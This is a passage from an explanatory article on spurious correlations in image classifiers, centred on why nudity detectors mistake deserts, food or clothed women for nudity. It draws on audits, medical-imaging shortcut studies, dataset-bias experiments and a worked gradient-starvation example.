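The maps for CLIP-classifier centred on the face in almost every picture, including those with a more sexual tone. In one picture, the map highlighted a woman's face although the man next to her was much more exposed. A face is not a core feature of nudity, so the focus on faces looks like a shortcut. It also matches the gap between women and men in the counts.

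CLIP-distance wrongly flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. Neither of the other two classifiers flagged the pictures that showed only food. CLIP-distance's heatmaps for doughnuts marked the hole, and when someone was eating, they marked the food, whereas NSFW-CNN's marked the mouth. Leu and colleagues suspect that some of the 17 undisclosed concepts have shapes similar to these foods. A doughnut was also among the three mistakes that Gizmodo recorded with its phone app. Skin tones seemed a plausible cause there, but the hole would be a better explanation if the app worked like CLIP-distance.

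The researchers picked the heatmaps as examples and gave no counts of how often each theme occurred. The heatmaps can help in choosing which patterns to test, but most of the audit's evidence comes from the error rates.

### What the control pictures imply for deserts

The control set is the best available evidence on pictures without people, and the three designs had clearly different error rates on it. CLIP-classifier flagged one of the 11,685 pictures. Allowing for chance, its true error rate on such pictures is probably below one in 2,000. CLIP-distance flagged 131, or 1.12%, which is close to its rate on the pictures of people in MSCOCO.

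A rule based mainly on skin-like colour would have done much worse than CLIP-classifier here, since wood, food and sand share that colour. Forsyth and Fleck's skin-colour filter flagged 11.3% of its control pictures, although some of those did show people. A modern classifier that rarely mistakes objects for bodies can still make frequent mistakes about clothed people. Of 9,900 harmless pictures on a phone, CLIP-classifier would flag about one if they resembled the control set, and more than 1,800 if they resembled the GCC pictures of women.

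This makes the sand-dune error look unlikely for CLIP-classifier but doesn't rule it out. Leu and colleagues do not say how many of the control pictures showed deserts. If one in 1,000 did, the sample included about 12, and the classifier flagged at most one of them. If only one in 10,000 did, the sample probably included one desert or none, and the result provides almost no evidence about how the classifier handles deserts. No one appears to have published a test of a trained nudity classifier on real photographs of deserts, dunes or beaches. Testing any released model on a few hundred such photographs would show whether it makes this error.

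The audit also did not measure how often the classifiers missed nudity, so a program that never flagged anything would have had perfect results. Leu and colleagues explain that reliable collections of NSFW pictures are lacking and that downloading them raises ethical problems. The demographic labels record how a person looked to an annotator and allow only two genders and two skin tones. The error rates also depend on the thresholds, so the table does not show which design is best.

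### Nudity in art and in pornography

Another audit from the same year, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024), did measure missed pornography. It tested three free classifiers: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (a version of open_nsfw), and Private Detector from the dating app Bumble. An activist group supplied 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored, and the researchers added 3,173 nudes from the WikiArt collection and 3,043 recent pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table shows the share of each set that the classifiers flagged.

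| Pictures | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at recognising art. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 caught almost the same share of pornography, yet OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many of the WikiArt nudes as NudeNet. Both use a 50-layer residual network, so the difference probably comes from their training images and labels.

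Most of these flags differ from the sand-dune error because the artworks do show naked bodies. They count as false positives because Riccio and colleagues decided that all art should pass, which is a policy choice. Some results still suggest misleading patterns. The five censored works that all three classifiers flagged are no more explicit than the 55 that all three passed, but they tend to place the body near the centre with little around it. NudeNet also flagged 8.3% of female nudes and 5.5% of male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 showed no such gap.

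Of the 81 WikiArt pictures that all three classifiers flagged, 75 contained a female body. This is less striking given that the collection has four times as many pictures of female nudity as of male nudity.

### The Guardian's test of commercial services

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data or design of the moderation classifiers that large companies sell. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through the services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). Some of these services score "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is. Raciness is a looser category than nudity, and people in different cultures would label it differently.

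Google's image classifier gave its highest raciness score to a US National Cancer Institute picture showing how to examine a breast. Microsoft's rated the same picture explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity. Microsoft's classifier also gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and a comparable picture of men 14%.

The most informative test involved Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists. Microsoft's service scored a photo of him in long trousers with a bare chest below 22% for raciness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% with the bra held beside him. His chest was as bare in the last photo as in the first, so the bra, or something that came with it, must have raised the score. Most of the picture stayed the same in this test, whereas Leu and colleagues could only compare different people in different pictures.

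That test covered only one man and one garment. The Guardian published its examples without error rates, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's initial results did not suggest a disproportionately high rate of false positives for women. Checking this became harder during the journalists' investigation. In June 2021 anyone could upload a picture to Microsoft's demonstration page, but a month later a test required an account and some programming. The scores describe the services of that period and may no longer apply.

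### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have looked more closely at missed nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a nudity detector by hand on pictures chosen for their obvious nudity. The detector missed 21% of the exposed body parts in one set and 25% in another, and also produced false detections. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* generated 36,000 pictures with varied contexts, such as a nude person in a clothed crowd, and the classifiers it tested missed 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual content.

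A classifier that has learned to recognize nudity by its typical setting would probably fail in this way when the setting changes. It could flag a harmless picture that has the usual surroundings and pass a nude one that lacks them.

The best evidence on a system in daily use comes from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected the posts behind 10.7 million labels from 2025, of which 7.3 million were "porn" labels. Half of the "porn" labels appeared within 7.1 seconds, so the researchers infer that a program applied them. They then judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones themselves, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In the random sample, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had labelled, so the service caught about 22% of them.

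Those two percentages do not measure the precision of a nudity classifier, because they cover every kind of label, including rudeness and spam, and many of the posts contain only text. Bluesky does not disclose exactly how it applies its labels, so the design of the system that applies the fast ones is unknown.

User reports come closer to the sand-dune error, but they are anecdotes. In *False positives*, an undated comment on the page of an open classifier, Dolfik complained that skin-like colours triggered it. Another user agreed, but neither gave a test or a count. In *False positives on Coffee cup images*, a user reported that another open-source classifier flagged coffee cups as pornography. The maintainer promised to add cups to the next training set, but later wrote that other work had to come first and advised the user to retrain the model.

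Researchers also use these classifiers as measuring instruments. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran a classifier from 2018 on generated pictures to compare how often image generators sexualise women and men. If that classifier flags clothed women more readily, as NSFW-CNN does, part of the measured difference belongs to the classifier. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) guards against this by measuring exposed skin separately. It uses a program that divides each person into regions and calculates

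skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

where each term is an area in pixels. Facial skin does not count as exposed, so a portrait gets no higher value for being a close-up. With such a measure, Leu and colleagues could have compared women and men who showed the same amount of skin.

The company Freepik made the classifier in *Bias at the End of the Score*. It updates the first design by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The classifier sorts images into four categories, from neutral to high. Freepik fine-tuned it on 100,000 images with synthetic labels, which usually means another program assigned the labels.

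NudeNet's developers first trained their network on 160,000 pictures labelled by Yahoo's classifier, open_nsfw, and then on a collection of their own. Any desert photo among them that open_nsfw mistook for pornography would have entered the first round of training with the wrong label.

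## How misleading patterns enter the training data

A training collection can have the correct label on every picture and still mislead a classifier. The trouble comes from how people gathered the pictures and what they left out. Suppose that a property a, such as a large skin-coloured area, predicts the label y in the training data. It becomes misleading when

P_train(y | a) ≠ P_use(y | a)

The left side is the share of training images with the property that also have the label. The right side is the same share among the images the classifier is used on. For the colour rule in the invented example, the left side was 96%, while the right side was about 20% on the phone with few nudes and 9% once the owner had many desert photos.

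Writing the probabilities as odds separates the effect of the base rate from that of the desert photos:

P(nude | skin) / P(not nude | skin) = [P(skin | nude) / P(skin | not nude)] × [P(nude) / P(not nude)]

The last factor depends only on the base rate, so a developer who knows the new base rate can adjust the scores for it. The first factor on the right measures how strongly colour itself indicates nudity. It was 0.96 / 0.04 = 24 both in the training collection and on the first phone, but the desert photos cut it to 0.96 / 0.10 = 9.6. Developers can make this factor differ between training and use in several ways without mislabelling any images.

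### Animals and their usual surroundings

Misleading patterns can enter training data because people photograph things where they usually are. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows through Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the water, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow". The paper uses these pictures as an illustration, and its measurements concern wild animals. "Cow" may also have been sixth on the list.

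Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when they sense heat or motion. Each camera's background hardly changes from picture to picture, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. Each location had its own mix of species, so a particular bush or slope could help predict which animal was in the picture.

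The researchers trained a network on 13,553 images from ten of the locations, then tested it on other images from those ten and on images from nine locations not used in training. At the ten training locations, they used images from even days for training and odd days for testing, so that both sets covered the same seasons. The table shows the share of animals the network misidentified, excluding empty frames.

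| What the network saw | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled in both rows. Differences in species probably don't explain the increase, because the two test sets had a similar overall mix of animals. Training on more pictures from the same places helped little. With cropped images, using all the available pictures instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new locations from 80.6% to 83.4%.

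The second row suggests that scenery alone doesn't explain the gap between familiar and new locations. Cropping removes most of the background and roughly halves the errors, but the relative gap is slightly larger than before. A crop still contains a rim of background and the camera's lighting, which was infrared for some cameras and a white flash for others. The same individual animals may also have returned to the same cameras. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy the network lost at new locations, but not how much of that loss came from the background.

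A separate program that only had to locate animals, not identify them, performed much better at new locations. Its average precision, a score out of 100 that combines precision at many thresholds, was about 77 at familiar locations and 70 or 71 at new ones. The difference nearly vanished when Beery and colleagues gave the program the whole burst of frames from each trigger.

They kept to one region so that the plants and animals would stay the same, and planned to try new regions later. Eight years on, that harder case is still a research problem for animal classifiers. *WildIng* (2026) addresses it with a model designed for geographical shift, using the American pictures and a collection from the African savanna.

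Nude pictures also have usual surroundings, such as a bed or a bathroom, which could mislead a classifier the way the pasture does. This explanation fits sand dunes less well, since few people would expect them to be a common setting for pornography. Dunes resemble the subject of nude pictures in colour and perhaps in shape.

### Hospitals with different amounts of disease

Developers often combine pictures from several sources to get enough images. If one source supplies most of the positive examples, anything that identifies the source also predicts the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health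 (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A program could ignore the X-ray and rank every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image. About 91% of the pneumonia images in these two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Given a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the program would therefore rank the pair correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. Both images come from the same hospital about a quarter of the time, and these ties count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test images and got 0.861.

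Their network, trained on X-rays from both hospitals, scored 0.931 on new images from the same two. When they tested it on each hospital separately, the score fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Knowing which hospital an image came from cannot help to rank images from a single hospital, so the drop suggests how much the network had gained from telling the two apart. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

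A second network, trained only to identify the hospital system, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token was not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, processing or image compression could leave such clues throughout an image.

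To test whether the unequal disease rates were responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of all the patients had pneumonia. The datasets differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
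|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the difference between the rates grew, its score at the training hospitals rose, although it was no better at reading X-rays. This is unusually direct evidence because the researchers changed the correlation themselves and measured the effect on the score.

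The harm at the third hospital is less certain. The scores in the Indiana column fall as the rates diverge, but the Indiana collection had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the margins of error overlap. In the experiment with the natural disease rates, the network trained on both hospitals did somewhat better in Indiana than networks trained on Mount Sinai or the NIH alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. Combining sources may have helped it there, but doing so also produced a test score of 0.931, which would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to buy the system.

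Some of the difference in disease rates may have come from the labels. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as possible, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana images were of outpatients.

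Training and testing within a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors on 6,254 images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

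If developers took all their nude pictures from pornography sites and all their safe ones from a stock-photo library, a nudity classifier could separate the two sets quite well by image size, compression and studio lighting. Yahoo's engineers shrank every training picture to the same size, which would hide some of these differences but probably not all.

### COVID-19 and the extreme case

In 2020 many research groups rushed to train networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few images of the new disease existed, so developers often combined a collection of COVID-19 cases with an older collection of other patients. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, the source predicts the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who studied these systems at the University of Washington, calls this worst-case confounding and told the university's Allen School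 (2021) that a system can then "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent detectors relied on such confounding factors. They built a network representative of those in dozens of published studies, then varied it slightly. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays, because two training runs with the same instructions can produce different networks. The networks performed worse on datasets from elsewhere. Because the researchers tested so many versions, this result is unlikely to be due to one unusual network.

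Larger and more varied collections did not immediately solve the problem. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used richer data than earlier studies and still found that accuracy was high on sources the network had seen but poor on others. They suggest that networks can pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how staff position patients.

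Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, whose images ran from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022. A shortcut could produce such a drop, but so could changes in the disease, the patients or the treatment over those two years, so the lower score alone does not establish what the network was using.

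According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, developers often test X-ray classifiers only on images from the same population as the training data. They therefore miss the drop in performance, which they could have discovered before anyone relied on the system.

### Ink beside a mole

The people who make or prepare a diagnosis sometimes leave a visible mark in the picture. Doctors may draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple surgical dye, before they photograph it or cut it out. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how such ink affects a network that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was approved as a medical device in the European market. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles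 or melanomas.

Ink from doctors' pens raised the network's melanoma scores, so it flagged more harmless moles as suspected cancers. In Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), Winkler said the markings had "significantly interfered" with the correct diagnosis of moles.

The probable explanation is that doctors mark the lesions that worry them. In an archive of old photographs, ink would then be more common beside melanomas than beside moles nobody worried about. P(melanoma | ink) would be high in the training data, and much lower in a clinic where a doctor marks every mole before photographing it. The experiment measured how the trained network reacted to ink, so this explanation is an inference about the training images. Counting the inked melanomas among those images would test it more directly.

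Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so tubes are common in the NIH images labelled as showing it. A network could learn to find the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse, and then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need the diagnosis most. Testing the network at a second hospital might not expose this shortcut, because doctors there use chest tubes too and the misleading pattern would be the same.

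A website's logo could act like the ink, as a copyright watermark did for horses in one widely used image collection. If pornographic training pictures often carried the logos of the sites they came from, the network could learn the logos. None of the published audits of nudity classifiers described so far tested for this.

### Deserts missing from the safe pictures

Misleading patterns can also arise because the training data lacks certain images. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, give the example of boats. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a classifier can find boats by finding water unless its negative examples include plenty of rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

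The arithmetic of standard training shows why the negative examples matter. The average loss over all n training images is also a weighted average over the groups:

L = Σ (n_g / n) × L_g

The training loss measures errors only on the images the developers collected. If those include no skin-coloured images without nudity, such as deserts, the loss is unaffected by how badly the classifier would treat them. A rule that detects skin-like colour can then have the same training loss as a rule that detects bodies, so training on these images does not favour the second. Adding a few deserts changes little, because if one training picture in 10,000 shows a desert, classifying every desert as nude adds only 0.01 percentage points to the training error rate.

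This also fits the formal condition. If the negative examples include no skin-coloured pictures, P_train(nude | skin) is 100%, but the true probability is lower if users' phones contain any photos of deserts.

Torralba and Efros tested part of the argument by training car detectors on six image collections, each with its own negative examples. They then tested each detector on cars from its own collection but drew the negatives from all six. The number of negatives stayed the same, so any loss came from the kind of negatives. Average precision fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for one collection, from 62.4 to 51.3 for another and from 56.3 to 47.1 for a third. Person detectors trained on the same three collections lost between 15% and 22%.

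The detector trained on ImageNet lost no performance in either test, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the wide variety of its negative examples. Two other collections also showed little or no loss, but they think those collections were too easy. The experiment shows that unfamiliar harmless pictures can cause false alarms, but not that the detectors had learned to find water in place of boats or the road in place of cars. Torralba and Efros left that question open because testing it would take a huge amount of labelled data.

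If the police software learned from examples that included few harmless pictures of deserts, nothing in its training would have discouraged it from flagging sand. This could explain the London error, but it is a guess because nobody has published the software's training data. The explanation would not apply if the software used a hand-written colour rule, which does not learn from examples.

Almost any collection of safe photographs includes faces, hands and wooden furniture, so a network that flagged every skin-like colour would make many mistakes in training and would have to learn a narrower rule. It might, for example, classify a large, smooth, skin-coloured area as nudity unless the picture also contains clothes or furniture. This rule would allow portraits and living rooms but flag an empty desert, which contains neither. A developer could therefore include thousands of harmless skin-coloured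 pictures in the training data and still end up with a classifier that mistakes dunes for nudity.

Such a gap could also explain the high scores of some deserts that Goh generated from open_nsfw, if the landscapes among the network's safe training pictures were mostly green hills and water. Yahoo could check this by counting the deserts among those pictures, adding a few thousand more and retraining the network. If the desert scores fell while the scores of real nudes stayed high, missing negatives would be a good explanation.

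### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

All these routes leave traces in a collection, and Torralba and Efros found a simple way to detect them. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 object recognition datasets and trained a classifier to name the dataset each image came from. Most of the datasets' creators had tried to make their collections as varied as possible, so the task should have been very hard. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which is much simpler than a modern neural network, yet it named the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with about 8% for guessing. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Most people in the researchers' own laboratories got more than 75% right when they tried to name the datasets themselves.

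Some of the differences between datasets reflect their purposes, since some collected pictures of city streets and others pictures of single objects. To account for this, the researchers repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still identified the source dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Cars in one dataset tended to be shown from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars. The researchers found similar patterns in everyday searches, where nearly all the mugs in Google's image results had the handle on the right.

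They then tested each classifier on datasets it hadn't been trained on. On average, classifiers that identified pictures with cars scored 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. For pictures with people, the averages were 43.7 and 23.4. Some datasets are easier than others, which distorts individual comparisons. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people did better on the other datasets on average, helped by an easy one on which it scored 76.7. But the gap remains when classifiers are compared on the same test set. On cars from the PASCAL dataset, a classifier trained on PASCAL scored 35.2, while those trained on the other datasets averaged 22.7.

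Adding pictures from a different dataset helped much less than adding pictures from the same one. The researchers estimated that one car picture from the LabelMe dataset was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL picture for training a PASCAL classifier, and that a modest improvement would take some 50,000 LabelMe pictures.

By the 2020s, researchers were training on far larger collections from the web, but these still differed in recognizable ways. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with modern neural networks and three of these collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They report that a network named the right collection for 84.7% of images it had not seen, while guessing would be right a third of the time.

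A large network can memorise its training pictures, so Liu and He also ran a control in which the supposed datasets were random samples from one dataset. Such samples have no consistent differences, so a network can tell their training images apart only by memorising them. Memorising does not help with new images, so they conclude that it cannot explain their result. They also found that features learned by naming datasets were useful for other tasks, which suggests that the network had learned something about the content of the pictures, and not only traces of file formats or cameras.

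The 84.7% accuracy shows that these collections differ consistently, despite their size, but it does not measure the harm those differences cause. They can mislead a nudity classifier only if the sources also contain different shares of nude pictures, as Zech's hospitals had different shares of pneumonia cases. If nude pictures were equally common in all three web collections, knowing a picture's source would not help predict its label. The classifier must also use the differences, and their link to nudity must weaken or break once the classifier is in use. A dataset whose sources could not be told apart could still mislead a classifier, because every source might lack deserts.

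Later researchers have tried to find out what the networks detect. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) tried to identify the exact forms of the differences by transforming images so that only one kind of information remained. It treats them mainly as differences in which real-world objects and concepts each collection covers. That is the kind that matters for missing negatives, though the study concerns general collections, not nudity.

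*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists studies that applied the test beyond ordinary photographs, to pictures of facial emotions, number plates and road scenes, and to brain scans from 15 public datasets. It also reconsiders what the test measures in web-scale collections, and turns to grouping images by content without labels. The accuracy of a dataset classifier is a useful warning, but someone still has to find the pattern behind it and check whether that pattern affects the task.

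### The network that detected the weather

The best-known example of a misleading pattern probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It works perfectly on the original photographs but does no better than chance on new ones. Somebody then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

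*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, which differ on almost every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and in some versions the tank photos are the sunny ones. The network detects clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. No version traces back to a firsthand report.

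Much of the story's fame comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research. In a 1992 article that *Detecting Tanks* reproduces, he and Stuart Dreyfus introduce it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year in nearly the same words, but without calling it a legend.

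The story may come from a real exchange. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said at the meeting that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this, but people may have later retold his suggestion as a discovery.

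The speaker could have been describing work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who in 1964 published a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs, but this link is conjecture. If it is right, the legend is unfair to them, because a related 1962 report describes a processing step that removes overall brightness from the images. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. That secrecy would have kept the researchers from answering the rumour.

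According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the story also exaggerates the danger for modern networks. Developers routinely standardise the brightness of training pictures or vary it at random, and they usually start from a network already trained on a large, varied collection. These steps make a network unlikely to rely on brightness alone. The essay adds that if biased data often made systems useless in practice, people would have real cases to cite instead of this one.

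That objection to the tank story is fair, but it covers only part of the problem. Zech's network had also been trained on ImageNet first, and it still used the difference between hospitals. A regulator had approved Winkler's network, which still responded to ink. Both networks were of some use, which is partly why their faults were easy to miss. The popular story of a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them also needs correcting, because the researchers had trained that network badly on purpose.

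## Why training favours the misleading pattern

Standard training minimises only the average error, and a network can make that low by relying on skin-like colour when colour separates most of the nude pictures from the safe ones. If colour agrees with the label in 95% of the images, a classifier that follows it gets 5% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The network could still learn to recognise bodies, but that would correct at most the remaining 5% of images, which are exceptions such as deserts.

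Sometimes a classifier can reach the lowest average error only by using the misleading feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off, for a family of regression models, between relying little on a spurious correlation and predicting well on new data from the same source. This is easy to understand when the core feature is unreliable. If a blanket hides most of a body, for example, colour adds information. Less obviously, a classifier can also rely on colour when shape is never wrong, and a short calculation shows how.

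### A classifier with two weights

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each image. Colour is +1 if the image is mostly skin-coloured and −1 if it isn't, and it agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. Shape is +0.2 if the image contains an unclothed body and −0.2 if it doesn't, so it always agrees. The small value stands for the fact that a body's shape is harder to extract from pixels than their colour. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and turns the sum into a probability:

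z = w_colour × colour + w_shape × shape

P(nude) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The classifier flags the image if z is above zero. Training starts with both weights at zero, and at each step adds to each weight its "pull", which is the average over all training images of

(1 − q) × y × feature

Here y is +1 for a nude image and −1 for any other, and q is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the correct label. An image therefore has a large effect on the training update while the classifier gets it wrong, and hardly any once the classifier is confidently right.

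At the start, q is 0.5 for every image:

pull on colour = 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45

pull on shape = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The colour weight grows four and a half times as fast. To see what this does to shape, leave the shape weight at zero and train the colour weight until its own pull disappears. That happens when the images where colour is right pull exactly as hard as the exceptions:

0.95 × (1 − q) = 0.05 × q

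In this equation q belongs to the images where colour is right. The solution is q = 0.95, which requires a colour weight of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. The correct label now has a probability of 0.95 on most images and 0.05 on the exceptions, so

pull on shape = 0.2 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.019

The pull on shape has dropped to less than a fifth of its initial value, although shape is as informative as before.

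A dune has colour +1 and shape −0.2, so its score is 2.94 − 0.2 × w_shape. With no weight on shape, the classifier gives it a 95% probability of showing nudity. The score falls below zero only when the shape weight exceeds 2.94 / 0.2, or about 14.7. Reaching that weight would take about 775 steps even if the pull stayed at 0.019.

Training both weights together is a little faster, because the colour weight shrinks again as the shape weight grows. The classifier then labels the dune safe after roughly 600 steps, when the colour weight is about 1.8 and the shape weight is about 9.0. But it reaches 95% accuracy after the first step and stays there until it labels the dune correctly. A developer watching only the average accuracy would see no progress for hundreds of steps and might reasonably stop training.

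The result depends on the strength of the shape signal and on the exceptions in the training images. If shape were as strong a signal as colour, at ±1, its first pull would be 0.50 against colour's 0.45, and the classifier would get the dune right from the first step. If the training images contained no exceptions, every step would add five times as much to the colour weight as to the shape weight. The dune's score would then always be 0.96 times the colour weight, which is positive, so no amount of training would correct the error. This case corresponds to a collection of safe pictures without deserts.

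### Simple features and complex ones

The regression has one number for how reliably colour indicates the label and another for how strongly the input expresses shape. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes work by Hermann and colleagues that uses the same distinction for neural networks. They define a feature's predictivity as how reliably it indicates the label and its availability as how easily a network can extract it, and find that which features a network uses depends on both.

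Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how far availability can outweigh predictivity in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature. A simple feature needs only one piece, while a complex feature in which the classes alternate in, for example, seven bands along a line needs six.

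In one experiment, a simple feature could predict 95% of the labels, and each of many complex, seven-band features could predict all of them. Networks trained on this data got about 95% of new examples right. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature, but scrambling all the complex ones did not change it. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was missing from the training data, so they were able to learn the complex features and had enough examples to do it.

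Shah and colleagues repeated the test with pictures. They placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to sort the pairs perfectly by digit and ignored the photograph. Swapping in a different photograph left their scores essentially unchanged. One of these networks, when trained on the photographs alone, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

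They also proved a version of this tendency, known as simplicity bias, for a network with a single hidden layer. After training, the weights on the simple feature are far larger than those on a more complex, three-band feature, which have hardly moved from their random starting values. Unlike the regression result, this one doesn't require the complex feature to be a fainter signal, and it holds even when the gap between the classes is much wider along that feature.

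These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had no general definition of a feature, so they had to build data in which they could say what the features were. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the misleading patterns in real photographs are simple. The hypothesis is plausible for nudity, because a program can judge colour one pixel at a time, as Jones and Rehg's did, but must relate parts of the picture to each other to recognise a body.

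### Gradient starvation

The drop from 0.10 to 0.019 in the regression is an example of gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Once a network classifies most images correctly using one feature, those images contribute little to further training, and the network learns other features slowly or not at all.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a formal definition. If s₁ is the strength of feature 1 in the training data and z₂* is how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

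dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

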